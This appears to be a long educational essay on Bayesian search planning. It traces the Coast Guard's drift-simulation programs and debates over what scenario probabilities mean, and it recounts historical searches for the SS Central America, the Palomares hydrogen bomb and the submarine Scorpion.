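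The misread image also affects the detection probability. For a sonar search, that probability must include both the chance that the instrument records the object and the chance that someone recognizes it. Suppose the sonar had a 95% chance of recording the wreck and the operators had a 50% chance of recognizing it, so that the detection probability was 0.475. After an unsuccessful pass, a planner who used 0.95 would cut a square with a 2% probability to 0.1%, before rescaling, instead of about 1%. The planner would then direct the next voyage away from a wreck that the sonar had already recorded.

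The group found the ship in 1988, though published accounts disagree about the year. Evans's account, which comes from someone who was in the control room, puts the find in the season after the disappointment of 1987, and TIME's *Finders Keepers* also gives 1988. NOVA's *Who Owns Lost Ships?* and Doug Samuelson's 2017 profile of Stone give 1987.

The earlier date probably comes from the courts. The docket number in *Columbus-America Discovery Group v. Sailing Vessel* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 1990) shows that the group sued in 1987, when it was still investigating the wrong wrecks. The title of the case defines a box of sea about four nautical miles on a side, "believed to be" the site of the *Central America*. The center of the box is about 13 nautical miles northeast of Herndon's fix, which is where a one-knot current would have carried the ship in 13 hours.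 The group made the claim before it found the ship, so the box is not good evidence of where the wreck lay or how well the simulation worked, even though the fit is striking.

In *Revisiting the SS Central America search*, Stone (2010) reviews how he produced the distribution and criticizes the analysis in light of information that emerged after his 1992 article.

### CASP and SAROPS

The U.S. Coast Guard had been simulating drift for more than a decade when Stone began work on the *Central America*. Its Computer-Assisted Search Planning system, CASP, came from the same circle of analysts. Richardson, Stone and colleagues recall in *Early maritime applications of particle filtering* (2003) that they began programming it in the summer of 1970 and finished the basic version in mid-1971. The Coast Guard put it into service in 1974. The mainframe had so little memory that the program kept its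 particles on disk and read them in one at a time, each as a record of latitude, longitude and weight.

CASP offered users three ways to describe where the trouble began:

- If someone had reported a position, the user could put a two-dimensional bell curve around it, and could then shift each particle by a random distance and direction.
- If a fisherman had gone missing somewhere on known fishing grounds, the user could draw a polygon and spread the particles evenly inside it.
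- If the boat or aircraft had filed a plan, the user could scatter the particles around its intended track.

A planner could combine all three to represent different scenarios. Suppose a boat's owner usually fishes one bank but told a friend he might visit another harbor. The planner could give the polygon around the bank a weight of 0.7 and the track to the harbor a weight of 0.3, and CASP would simulate the drift of both groups of particles together. CASP took winds and currents from Navy data and used random draws to represent the errors in those data.

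After an unsuccessful search, the planner looked up the detection probability d in manuals and tables. The program multiplied the weight of every particle in the searched area by 1 − d, the same factor that Bayes' rule applies to a searched cell.

When the object drifts, updating the weights of simulated particles works better than updating the cells of a map. Suppose the aircraft searched on Monday. By Tuesday, the particles it covered have drifted away with their reduced weights, and others that nobody has searched for have drifted in. The square of sea that the aircraft covered may be worth searching again, and a square that no one has visited may be full of particles that Monday's search made less likely.

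The same calculation updates the scenario weights if each particle is labeled with its scenario, so nobody has to judge separately how much a failed search should count against each scenario. Richardson and colleagues added such a label in a later program that tracked Soviet submarines in the Mediterranean. Suppose 6,000 particles belong to scenario A and 4,000 to B, and a search with a detection probability of 0.75 covers 4,000 of the A particles and 500 of the B particles but finds nothing. The A particles then count for 3,000 and the B particles for 3,625, so A's weight falls from 60% to 45%.

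The method was easy to adapt. In 1973 a collision in the Gulf of Mexico scattered 520 containers of cyanide, and one of the analysts quickly wrote a version of CASP that tracked many objects at once. It estimated where the missing containers were, and when and where they might come ashore, based on where others had already been found.

The Coast Guard replaced CASP with SAROPS, the program behind the *Rockefeller* simulations, in 2007. Stone's company, Metron, wrote the part that makes the maps and recommends where to search. Other firms built the interface and a server that supplies weather and ocean data from around the world. According to Samuelson's profile, SAROPS also drew on theory about finding people alive, so a planner may search first for a sailor in the water even when a search would be more likely to find a raft.

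### What more particles can and cannot fix

Adding particles only reduces the randomness of the count, and often even this is unnecessary. Richardson and colleagues point out that searchers with little time don't need a very precise map, since they will cover only the best areas.

A simulation with too few particles can, by chance, rule out cells that initially look unlikely. A cell with a probability of one in 10,000 receives one particle on average in a run of 10,000, but it has a 37% chance of receiving none. Its probability on the map is then zero, and no later evidence can raise it.

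Failed searches make the problem worse, because they move probability toward the places with the fewest particles. Suppose 9,900 of 10,000 particles lie in the main search area and 100 lie outside it. Three independent searches of the main area, each with a detection probability of 0.9, find nothing. The 9,900 particles inside now have the combined weight of about 10, so the 100 outside hold 91% of the probability, almost 1% each. The map becomes a set of spikes whose positions are largely due to chance.

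Programmers call this particle starvation. The original CASP did nothing about it, but the Navy version that followed used a method called "Russian roulette and splitting". The program divides each particle's weight by the average weight. A particle with a ratio of 2.3 gets two copies and a 30% chance of a third, while one with a ratio of 0.4 has a 40% chance of surviving. All survivors then get equal weights.

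Copying particles works for submarines and life rafts because the copies drift apart as the simulation continues. It helps much less with a wreck, because copies of a particle on the seabed stay at the same point and don't fill the gaps between the old particles. For a wreck, it is better to rerun the drift from the start, draw many more particles for the unlikely places, give each a smaller share of the probability, and then apply the failed searches to the new set.

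Simulating more particles makes the map smoother but doesn't correct an error they all share. If the current in the data is a quarter of a knot too fast, every particle drifting for 13 hours from Herndon's fix ends up 3.25 nautical miles too far along, even in a run of a million particles.

Shared errors can also distort the comparison between scenarios. Suppose that Herndon's fix and the rescue position were both exactly right, that the hull and the survivors moved only with the current, and that the data again make the current a quarter of a knot too fast. The forward run from the fix overshoots the wreck by 3.25 nautical miles, and the 12-hour backward run from the rescue position overshoots it by 3 nautical miles in the opposite direction. The two estimates are then more than six nautical miles apart even though the reports are consistent, and an analyst might treat them as rival scenarios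 and weigh one against the other. The two reported positions are 25 hours apart, so if both are right, the distance between them gives the current's average speed, and comparing that with the data would reveal the mistake.

An error in the wind data can affect the simulated drift in two ways, because strong wind pushes the hull and also drives the surface water that carries it. This was true of the *Central America* simulation, for which the team sensibly had a meteorologist model how the hurricane would have changed the currents.

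An analyst who suspects a shared error can draw its value once for each particle and keep that value for the whole drift, as in the last row of the table. If two sets of ocean data disagree, the analyst can run each as a separate scenario with its own weight. Both steps widen the map to reflect the doubt, but the analyst still has to judge how large the error might be and how much to trust each set of data.

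## What a probability can mean for an event that happens once

A simulation supplies the scenario distributions but not the scenario weights, and it is not obvious what the weights measure. The *Central America* sank once, and its captain's fix was either roughly right or it wasn't, so a weight of 0.6 on the fix being roughly right cannot measure how often it was right. Researchers in the foundations of probability disagree about whether such a number means anything. Bernard Koopman, who founded search theory, objected to the kind of probability that search planners now rely on.

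### Frequencies

On the frequency account, a probability describes a long run of similar events. In *On the Foundations of Probability and Statistics* (1940), Richard von Mises defines it using a "kollektiv", an endless sequence of observations in which the share of each result approaches a limit. The share must also approach the same limit in any part of the sequence selected by a rule that uses only earlier results. This second condition rules out gambling systems. In the alternating sequence 0, 1, 0, 1, the share of each digit approaches one half, but a gambler who bets on 1 at only the even-numbered terms wins every time, so the sequence is not a kollektiv. No real sequence is endless, and von Mises compares his idealization to the infinite straight lines of geometry.

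Life insurance fits this definition well. In a large group of healthy 40-year-old men, the share who live to 41 is the probability of survival within the group, but it is not the probability that any one of them will survive. Von Mises refuses to assign a probability to an isolated fact, and gives the example of whether Napoleon was a real person or a myth. Whether a battery explosion sank the *Scorpion* is the same kind of question.

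*Critical Notice*, the philosopher C. D. Broad's 1937 review of von Mises's book, lists games of chance, insurance and parts of physics as the clear cases for the theory and places the credibility of witnesses on the borderline. Much of the evidence for a scenario is on that borderline or beyond it. Nobody has a long series of U-boat commanders describing the same kind of sinking to the same kind of interrogator, comparable to insurers' records of many 40-year-olds.

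### A crash belongs to many classes

A frequentist could try to assign a probability to a single loss from the record of similar losses. But every loss is similar to others in many ways, and each way of grouping them gives its own frequency. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

Suppose an airliner disappears in a storm over the ocean, and a planner wants the probability that it hit the water within ten nautical miles of its last reported position. The table gives invented records for three classes that the flight belongs to.

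| Class of past accidents | Within ten miles | Frequency | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners lost while cruising | 40 of 100 | 40% | 5 points |
| Airliners lost while cruising in storms over the ocean | 6 of 10 | 60% | 15 points |
| The same, but only this model of aircraft | 1 of 2 | 50% | 35 points |

All three frequencies are correct. Von Mises sees no contradiction, because for him a probability describes a class, and one event can belong to several classes with different probabilities. But the planner has only one ship to send and needs a single probability to act on.

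Hans Reichenbach, another frequentist, wanted to allow for such cases. In *Probability and Induction* he separates the mathematical concept of probability from a second use of the word, connected with the "weight" of a statement about a single event. Unlike the scenario weights in a search, Reichenbach's weight comes from the frequency observed in a class of similar events. He advised choosing the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist.

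That advice is sensible, but the planner still has to use judgment. In the table, it probably selects the second class, provided the planner considers statistics from ten accidents reliable and statistics from two unreliable. Classes can also overlap without either containing the other. The planner might have good statistics for storms that disagree with good statistics for this model of aircraft, and almost none for the two together. The narrowest possible class contains only the flight that disappeared. Its frequency is either 0% or 100%, and the search is meant to find out which.

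Imagining repetitions of the event leads back to the problem of choosing a reference class. Stone and colleagues point out that nobody can recreate a crash 1,000 times. Even in a thought experiment, the planner would have to decide what stays the same each time. If every gust and control movement stays the same, the aircraft presumably hits the same patch of sea each time. If only the route and the weather forecast stay the same, the impacts spread out.

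### Propensities

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed another kind of objective probability, called propensity, in the 1950s, partly to deal with single cases. A propensity is a physical tendency of a set-up to produce a certain result, such as a loaded die's tendency to land on six. The die has this tendency even if someone throws it only once.

An aircraft that has lost its airspeed readings in a storm might have a propensity to come down within ten miles. That propensity would make a probability meaningful for this one flight, but the planner could get its value only from a physical model or from past accidents.

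A propensity also runs forward in time, from a set-up to its results, whereas the planner needs to reason backward from the results. A crash in a certain place may have a propensity to leave debris at a certain beach a year later, but the debris has no propensity to have made the aircraft crash where it did. The planner can use Bayes' rule to get the probability of a crash site given the debris from the probability of the debris given a crash site, but this requires a prior. Partly for such reasons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* says it is unclear whether some propensity theories satisfy all the axioms of probability.

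### Degrees of belief

On the subjective account, a probability of 0.6 measures how strongly a person believes something, given what that person knows. A sunken ship's position, for example, is fixed, and the probability describes the analyst's uncertainty about it. Two people with different information can give the same scenario different probabilities, and one person's probability can change as they learn more.

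The British philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out this view in the 1920s. In *Truth and Probability* he grants that frequencies give the simplest and least controversial interpretation of the mathematics of probability. But he thought that partial belief also obeys the rules of probability, and that one could measure it from a person's choices.

His method starts from a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about, such as the result of a coin toss. If the person is equally happy to bet on either side at the same stakes, their degree of belief in it is one half. The method then uses such fifty-fifty gambles to build a scale of value from 0 to 100, on which something is worth 50 if the person likes it as much as an even chance of the best and the worst outcome. This scale can be used to measure other beliefs. If the person likes having something worth 60 for certain as much as a gamble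 that gives 100 if scenario A is true and 0 if it is false, their degree of belief in A is 0.6.

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti independently reached a similar theory and took it further. In a passage that Patrick Suppes quotes in *Where do Bayesian priors come from*, de Finetti maintains that only subjective probabilities exist. But a search planner can use degrees of belief as scenario weights and still think that dice have propensities and that insurers measure frequencies.

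### Betting on three scenarios

Ramsey and de Finetti used an argument about bets to claim that even if a probability is only somebody's degree of belief, not just any number will do. The argument relies on the idea of a Dutch book, which the philosopher Alan Hájek defines as a set of bets at prices that guarantee a net loss.

Suppose an analyst is considering three mutually exclusive explanations for the loss of a submarine. The analyst gives 0.5 to a battery explosion, 0.4 to a collision and 0.3 to flooding, so the weights sum to 1.2. If these weights are degrees of belief, the analyst should consider $50 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the battery exploded, and $40 and $30 fair prices for similar tickets on a collision and flooding. Suppose the analyst buys all three tickets for $120. At most one can pay, so the analyst loses $20 if one of the explanations is true and $120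 if none is.

Weights that sum to 0.8 have the opposite problem, but only if the list is complete. The other person buys the three tickets from the analyst for $80. If one of the scenarios is true, the analyst pays out $100 and loses $20. If something else sank the submarine, the analyst keeps the $80. An analyst who puts the missing 0.2 on a catch-all scenario avoids a certain loss, because a fourth ticket at $20 raises the total price to $100, which is what the full set is certain to pay.

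The weight of a combined scenario also has to equal the sum of the weights of its parts. Suppose an analyst defines a fire and an explosion as mutually exclusive scenarios and gives 0.3 to the fire, 0.2 to the explosion and 0.4 to "a fire or an explosion". The analyst buys the two separate tickets for $50 and sells the combined one for $40. If either event happened, the analyst collects $100 and pays out $100, and if neither did, no ticket pays, so the analyst loses $10 in every case.

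De Finetti called a person's degrees of belief coherent if nobody can use them to construct a set of bets that guarantees the person a loss, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains. He proved that beliefs are coherent exactly when they obey the rules of probability: no weight is negative, a certainty gets 1, and the weight of "A or B" is the sum of their separate weights if A and B can't both be true.

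A longer version of the argument covers Bayes' rule. In the first section's example, cell A had a prior probability of 0.6, and a failed search with a detection probability of 0.75 lowered it to 0.27. Suppose an analyst announces before the search that a failure will make no difference and that A will stay at 0.6. The analyst's own numbers imply a 55% chance that the search will fail, and someone can use them to arrange three deals:

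- Before the search, the analyst sells for $27.27 a ticket that pays $100 if the wreck is in A. The deal is off if the search finds the wreck.
- Also before the search, the analyst pays $18 for a ticket worth $32.73 if the search fails.
- If the search does fail, the analyst pays $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the wreck is in A, since the analyst still believes in A to degree 0.6.

If the search finds the wreck, the analyst has lost the $18. If it fails, the two tickets on A cancel out, and the rest comes to 27.27 − 18 + 32.73 − 60, which is also a loss of $18. This version needs the stronger assumption that the analyst commits to a rule in advance. An analyst who thinks of a new scenario halfway through the search and redraws the whole map has made no such commitment.

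### What the bets prove

The obvious objection is that search planners don't bet with bookmakers. The philosopher David Christensen (1996) discusses a common reply, that the fault is the inconsistency and the lost money only reveals it. The analyst with weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 makes a mistake by valuing a set of tickets at $120 when the set can never pay more than $100, even if nobody offers to sell them.

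This reply also covers the reverse case. The same analyst would be willing to sell the three tickets for $120, which would guarantee a profit of at least $20. Incoherent beliefs can therefore lead to a sure profit as well as a sure loss. In both cases the analyst has misjudged what the tickets are worth, which is a problem even if the profit and loss would balance.

A more practical difficulty is that some bets on a wreck will never be settled. A ticket on a scenario that puts the submarine in a deep trench is worth less than one on an equally likely scenario that puts it on a shallow shelf, because nobody may ever reach the trench to check. The price measures the probability that the scenario is both true and eventually proved. An analyst who uses betting prices to find the weights has to imagine that every bet will be settled by a referee who already knows which scenario is true.

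The argument's main limit is that it doesn't favor any particular set of coherent weights. Weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 are as safe from a Dutch book as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. An analyst could pick three positive numbers at random, rescale them to sum to 1, and pass the test. Suppes complains that Ramsey considers what a measure of belief is good for but hardly discusses how people form their beliefs.

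A plan can therefore be the best one according to the analyst's probabilities and still be worse than another. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, separates the success rate that a planner calculates by averaging over the map from the rate that applies where the object really is. The earlier plan of 12 hours in A and 8 in B had a 64% chance of success under the planner's weights. Its true chance is 70% if the wreck is in A and 55% if it is in B, where an even split of the hours would have given 63%.

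Hong also shows that no method can produce a plan that maximizes the true probability at every moment. This is unsurprising, since such a plan would spend every hour in the right place. The planner can only make the best plan given what is known, which the weights are supposed to express.

### Allocating hours without naming any weights

A planner who finds all this too speculative might decide to do without weights and just divide up the ship's time. But the division implies weights. With exponential detection, as in the example with A and B, a plan that visits both cells is the best one only if

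p(A) / p(B) = e^((z(A) − z(B))/10)

where z(A) and z(B) are the hours spent in each. A planner who spends 15 hours in A and 5 in B acts as if A had a probability of 0.73. Ten hours in each imply 0.5, and all 20 hours in A imply at least 0.88.

So every division of 20 hours has some weights that would justify it, and testing the planner's choices requires more than one decision. Suppose the weather is equally likely to leave 20 or 30 hours for searching, and the planner prepares for both without writing down any probabilities. The first row of the table gives this planner's choices, and the second gives an alternative.

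| | With 20 hours | With 30 hours | Success if the wreck is in A | Success if it is in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original plans | 15 in A, 5 in B | 12 in A, 18 in B | 73.8% | 61.4% |
| Alternative | 11.5 in A, 8.5 in B | 16.5 in A, 13.5 in B | 74.6% | 65.7% |

The alternative is better wherever the wreck is, so the planner should prefer it even with no opinion about A and B. The original plans fail because they imply different weights for A, 0.73 with 20 hours and 0.35 with 30, although the weather is no evidence of where the wreck lies. The alternative uses 0.57 for both. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proved more generally that, under broad conditions, any plan that no other plan beats everywhere is the best plan for some set of weights, or the limit of such plans.

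*On rereading Savage* (2021) traces the American statistician Leonard Savage's theorem to two earlier lines of work. In its account, Ramsey and de Finetti's theorem about bets takes money as the measure of value and derives the probabilities. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took the probabilities as given and derived a measure of value. Savage derived both at once from a person's preferences in *Foundations of Statistics* (1954, revised 1972).

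Applied to a search, Savage's axioms require that the planner can rank any two plans and that the rankings do not go in a circle. A planner who preferred A to B, B to C and C to A would burn fuel moving the ship from A to C, from C to B and from B back to A, and would regard each move as an improvement. The axioms also require that the part two plans share does not affect the choice between them. If one plan searches A and C and the other searches B and C, with the same hours in C, the choice should depend only on A and B. Savage proved that a planner who satisfies these and a few more technical axioms acts as if maximizing an expected value, and that only one set of probabilities fits the planner's choices.

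People break the axioms, and not always through carelessness. Suppose good instruments put the probability of area R at exactly one third. Areas S and T share the other two thirds, but nobody knows in what proportion. If there were time to search only one area, many people would choose R over S because they know R's probability. If T were already going to be searched and there were time for one more area, many would add S instead of R, because S and T together have a known probability of two thirds. No weights fit both choices, because the first implies that S is less probable than R and the second implies the reverse. Daniel Ellsberg published the original version of this example, with colored balls in an urn, in 1961.

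Defenders of the axioms regard the pattern as an error that people should correct once it is pointed out. Others think it reasonable to treat a measured probability differently from a guess, and some of them replace the single weight with a range. The pattern has a drawback in a search, because the planner's preference between R and S changes with what else is on the schedule, even though the evidence about R and S stays the same.

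Inferring probabilities from a planner's choices also requires an assumption about what each outcome is worth. Spending 15 hours in A and 5 in B implies a probability ratio of 2.7 to 1 only if finding the wreck is worth the same in both places. If a wreck in A would be worth twice as much to a salvage company because A is shallow, the same hours imply a ratio of about 1.4 to 1, or a probability of 0.58 for A. Savage's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which possibility is true.

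### Equal weights

An analyst with no idea which scenario is true may want to give every scenario the same weight. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the principle of indifference, by which possibilities are equally probable if no evidence favors one over another. It seems to let the analyst set weights without a subjective judgment.

The probability that equal weights give depends on how the analyst divides up the possibilities. Two of the three stories about the *William Rockefeller* have it sinking before midnight, so weighting the stories equally gives a two-thirds probability that it did. If the analyst lists only the two times of sinking, weighting those equally gives one half.

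Treating equal areas of sea as equally probable is only one way to express ignorance about where an aircraft crashed. Suppose it must have crashed within 40 nautical miles of its last known position. If every square mile in that circle is equally probable, there is a 25% chance that the wreck lies within 20 miles of the center and a 4% chance that it lies within eight. If every distance from 0 to 40 miles is equally probable, the chances are 50% and 20%. Where the first ship goes would depend on which of these maps the searchers used. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey gives a well-known version of this problem, in which a factory makes cubes up to a foot wide. The chance that a cube is less than half a foot wide is 1/2, 1/4 or 1/8, depending on whether the widths, the areas of the faces or the volumes are equally probable.

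The physicist E. T. Jaynes generalized the principle by recommending the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. For a finite list of possibilities and no other information, that distribution again gives each possibility the same probability, so the answer still depends on which possibilities are listed.

An analyst who knows something about how the aircraft was lost can sometimes tell which division is better. An aircraft that turned in an unknown direction and flew for an unknown time is about as likely to have covered five miles as 35, which favors equal distances over equal areas. But an analyst who reasons this way is using evidence about how aircraft crash, and so is no longer indifferent. Someone who holds the subjective view can still choose equal weights, but has to defend them like any other weights.

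### Koopman's objection

Koopman thought Stone's 1975 book on search theory had too much abstract mathematics and too little physics, and Stone came to agree. Koopman also objected to subjective probabilities, but Stone didn't accept this objection because he found it hard to apply the theory without them. Samuelson adds that applying it without them seems impossible, since a shortage of data is more or less what makes something a search problem.

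The objection is surprising from Koopman, who had published a theory of intuitive probability in 1940. Terrence Fine describes the theory's axioms in *Logical (Conditional) Probability*. They apply to comparisons of the form "H₁, given evidence E₁, is no more probable than H₂, given evidence E₂". A person makes these comparisons by intuition, and the axioms only require them to be consistent. For example, if the first hypothesis is no more probable than the second, and the second is no more probable than the third, then the first must be no more probable than the third, each given its own evidence. Koopman wrote that the most basic comparisons rest on grounds "as much of the aesthetic as of the logical order".

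Koopman turned comparisons into numbers with an n-scale, a set of n exclusive possibilities that the person considers equally probable, like the tickets in a fair lottery. Suppose an analyst thinks a battery explosion is more probable than drawing one of five named tickets out of ten, and less probable than drawing one of seven. The analyst's probability for the explosion is then between 0.5 and 0.7. A lottery with 100 tickets could narrow this range, if the analyst can still make the comparisons. Koopman didn't insist that everyone can compare everything, and he gave no binding instructions for choosing the comparisons or the scales.

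In September 1940 von Mises, a leading frequentist, attacked a mathematical paper of that year as too subjective because it claimed that probability comes directly from intuition and precedes experience. He didn't name the author, but the sentence he quoted is almost certainly by Koopman, who later objected to Stone's probabilities.

In *An Operational Critique of Detection Laws*, Koopman (1979) explains how he reconciled the two positions. He thought people grasp the meaning of probability intuitively, but anyone who uses a numerical distribution to study the outside world must base it on objective evidence. He took this from the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who required scientists to state the operations by which they measure their quantities. On this view, probability gets its meaning from intuition, but people need evidence to measure it, much as they understand what "warmer" means before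 they have a thermometer.

Koopman's own wartime problems could meet this standard. Navigators can check the width of a bell curve around a navigational fix by taking many fixes from a known position, but there is no such check for a weight of 0.4 on a collision. De Finetti might answer that a bet is an operation that measures the analyst's opinion, but Koopman wanted a measurement of the world.

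Applied strictly, Koopman's rule would leave a planner with conflicting witnesses and no map. The planner would still have to send the ship somewhere, and its schedule would imply weights that nobody had written down or examined. A weaker version of the rule is easier to accept: analysts should name the evidence for the weight they give a scenario, so that others can check the evidence even if they can't check the number. Koopman's suspicion of numbers without measurements also has some merit. Suppes remarks in *The Measurement of Belief* that almost everyone in the subjective tradition feels some unease when asked for the next decimal place of a probability, although the tradition's main theories assume that there always is one.

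### When two careful analysts disagree

Suppose two analysts study the same file. One gives cell A a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.3. With 20 hours to spend, the first would search A for about 17 hours and B for 3, while the second would search A for 6 and B for 14. If both analysts are coherent, the theory gives no basis for saying that either has made a mistake.

The usual reply is that evidence brings the two analysts' probabilities together. If three searches of A, each with a detection probability of 0.75, find nothing, the first analyst's probability for A falls to 6% and the second's to 0.7%, and both will now search B. This works well in a laboratory, where more data keep arriving, but gathering evidence in a search takes ship time, and the budget may run out before the analysts agree. They must also agree on the detection probability. If the first analyst believes the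 sonar was faulty on all three passes, the failures will hardly lower that analyst's probability for A.

However, two frequentists who choose different rows of the accident table will disagree just as much as two analysts with different subjective probabilities, even though each frequentist uses a real count. An analyst who publishes the scenarios and their weights at least lets others see where they differ and redraw the map with their own weights.

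### Where frequencies do apply

Stone and colleagues are right that no frequency gives the probability map for a single crash, but their statement that frequencies "do not apply" is too strong for the map's inputs. For Air France Flight 447, analysts used the known accuracy of satellite positions, a body-drift formula that other researchers had fitted to data, and statistics from nine earlier accidents. The table lists some common inputs of this kind.

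| Input | Frequencies that help | Judgment that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Error in a reported position | Many fixes taken with similar instruments | Was this navigator, in this weather, typical? |
| Leeway | Measured drift of similar objects | Did the lost object float in the same way? |
| Distance from last contact to impact | Past accidents | Which accidents are similar enough? |
| Detection probability | Trials against test objects | Does the wreck look like them on sonar? |
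| Scenario weight | How often each cause has led to a loss | How far does the evidence in this case change that rate? |

The simulation also produces frequencies. The share of particles that end up in a cell is the frequency of that result among the simulated sinkings. Von Mises could accept this share as an estimate of a probability within the simulated sequence, but he would deny that it is the probability that the real wreck lies there. To treat it as that probability, the analyst has to believe that the simulated winds, currents and starting points represent what is known about the real ones.

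Frequencies can even contribute to a scenario weight. Suppose one scenario says that a ship's chronometer had gone badly wrong, and that records show this happening on one voyage in 20. The analyst starts with a probability of 5%. A passing captain reported that the ship seemed to be off its course, and the analyst judges such a report four times as probable if the chronometer had failed. Bayes' rule gives

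0.05 × 4 / (0.05 × 4 + 0.95) ≈ 0.17

The factor of four is a judgment, while the 5% comes from a count, but that count still depends on which voyages are counted. If chronometers failed on three of every 20 voyages that met a hurricane, and this ship met one, the same calculation starts from 15% and gives 41%.

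## Choosing the weights

Records like the one of failed chronometers are rare, so most scenario weights come from people's judgment. Navy analysts began using such weights in two searches in the 1960s, and the second has become a popular story about experts betting whisky on where a submarine was.

### The bomb off Palomares

On 17 January 1966 an American B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs collided with its refueling tanker above Palomares, in southern Spain. Searchers found three of the bombs on land within a day. Invention & Technology's *The Day They Lost The H-bomb* describes how engineers at Sandia, the laboratory that had designed the bomb's casing and parachutes, tried to work out where the fourth had gone.

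Each guess about which parachutes had opened was a scenario with its own location, because the wind would carry a slowly falling bomb farther. With the largest parachute open, a bomb would fall at about 28 feet per second, but one of the bombs on land had hit the ground at 390 feet per second with none open. If the missing bomb drifted as fast as a 60-knot wind over its last 10,000 feet, it would travel six nautical miles during a six-minute fall at the slower speed, but less than half a mile during a 26-second fall at the faster one.

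The engineers didn't know the wind speed. The tanker's navigator had put it at 110 knots, while weather stations had put it at 60 to 75. The engineers recommended searching a rectangle of about eight square nautical miles.

Then a fisherman, Francisco Simo Orts, said he had seen a "dead man" sink under a large parachute. Randall Maydew of Sandia sketched the bomb's parachutes for him, and Simo corrected the sketch of the larger one and added that it had swung as it fell. This matched the bomb's largest parachute, since the next largest hardly moves, and Maydew now trusted Simo over his own laboratory's calculations. Admiral William Guest, who commanded the search at sea, preferred the calculations until a pharmacist and his assistant reported a parachute in about the same spot and sonar picked up promising contacts there. He then gave high priority to a circle about two miles across, centered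 on Simo's sighting. The two men had disagreed about how much weight to give a witness, though neither needed to state a probability.

On 15 March the submersible *Alvin* followed a track in the mud down a steep slope and found the bomb almost exactly below the point the fisherman, Simo, had given. *How to Find a Missing H-Bomb*, from the newsletter Trench Art, focuses instead on bets made by Navy scientist John Craven's team and the probability map that came out of them. Richardson did make a map, but anyone who believed Simo would have searched the right place without it.

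The search did give the Navy a way to measure its progress. For each cell, analysts calculated a local effectiveness probability, the chance that all the searching so far would have found the bomb if it were there. They weighted these probabilities by the prior and added them up, as in the first section's formula for D, to get the search effectiveness probability. Analysts used the same measure two years later in the search for the *Scorpion*.

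### Nine scenarios for the *Scorpion*

The nuclear submarine *Scorpion* stopped answering messages in May 1968, on its way home across the Atlantic. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, an admiral organized a secret search on 24 May, and within four days he and other commanders believed the submarine had exploded and sunk. They had secret hydrophone (underwater microphone) recordings of sounds made on 22 May.

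Such recordings can also help locate a sound. The sound reaches two hydrophones at different times, and the difference places its source on a curve on the map. A third hydrophone gives another curve, and the source lies near where the two curves cross. Sound travels through seawater at roughly 1,500 meters per second, so for a source between two hydrophones, a one-second error in the time difference shifts the estimated position by about 750 meters.

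The Navy's research ship *Mizar* sailed from Norfolk on 2 June. HistoryNet reports that it spent June and July in an "area of special interest" that scientists had chosen southwest of the Azores. The ship was already searching when Craven, who led the analysis group, called Richardson to his office in Maryland. Richardson brought Stone, who had joined the same consulting firm a year earlier. Samuelson's profile of Stone says that Craven and Frank Andrews, a retired submarine captain, explained at the meeting how the *Scorpion* might have been lost, and Richardson agreed to turn their scenarios into a map. Craven told Stone to fly to the Azores the next evening.

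Craven's own favorite idea shows how much a scenario could rest on a small piece of evidence. He suggested that a torpedo had become active in its tube and that the crew had turned the submarine around to disarm it. Over 111.6 seconds of recordings, the difference between the arrival times at an eastern and a western sensor seemed to change by two seconds. If a source moves a distance d directly toward one sensor and away from the other, the time difference changes by

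2d / (speed of sound)

so two seconds correspond to about 1,500 meters, or 4,900 feet. To cover that distance in the time available, the *Scorpion* would have had to travel east at about 26 knots, although its planned course was roughly west-northwest.

Bruce Rule, who was the lead acoustic analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence for 42 years, lists this conjecture as disproven in *Why the USS SCORPION (SSN 589) Was Lost 50 years Ago* (2018). To check it, the engineer Dan McMillin retimed the signals to within a tenth of a second. In Rule's account, hydrogen from the submarine's battery exploded while the *Scorpion* was on its planned course, and the submarine sank for nearly 22 minutes before water pressure crushed its hull.

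Richardson simulated nine scenarios and combined them using what he and Stone later called credibility weights. Stone updated the probabilities aboard the *Mizar* with a slide rule, a book of tables and a small desktop calculator.

The *Mizar* towed a metal frame, which the crew called the fish, about 30 feet above the seabed. It held a camera, a magnetometer and a side-looking sonar. Samuelson's profile describes the sensors as poor, apart from the camera, and says the team had trouble navigating the fish. According to *NRL's Deep Sea Floor Search ERA* (Brundage, 1988), a history by a member of the Naval Research Laboratory team that built the equipment, the camera photographed a strip about 100 feet wide when towed at one knot. The final search area on Stone's map measures 12 by 10 nautical miles. Photographing all of it would have taken about 300 days of continuous towing, even with no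 overlap between strips, so the team needed to know where to start.

The camera recorded a bent piece of sheet metal, but nobody could link it to the *Scorpion*, and the ship moved on to other areas. Months later the team decided to go back, and on 28 October, within days of returning, the magnetometer and the sonar both detected a large object. The photographs showed part of the hull. It lay within 260 yards of the highest-probability cell on Richardson's map.

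### Who set the weights

James Surowiecki's 2004 book *The Wisdom of Crowds* made the search famous as an example of collective judgment. In its version, Craven gathered mathematicians, submarine specialists and salvage men and asked each to guess how likely the scenarios were, without consulting the others. They made their guesses as bets, with bottles of Chivas Regal as prizes. A reader who quotes the book in the forum thread *Finding the Scorpion & Bayesian inference* adds that the experts also bet on the submarine's speed and the steepness of its descent, and that the submarine was found 220 yards from where the group had said it would be. The reader wanted to use the method to plan land use, but couldn't tell whether it was meant for guessing or searching.

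Richardson and Stone, whose paper appeared three years after the search, say that the scenarios and weights "were postulated by others". Craven described his part to the New York Times in 2014, saying of his experts, "I gave probability scores to each scenario they came up with" (quoted from News Sniffer's copy of the article). According to a Slashdot summary of the same article, the men bet bottles of Chivas Regal to keep matters interesting.

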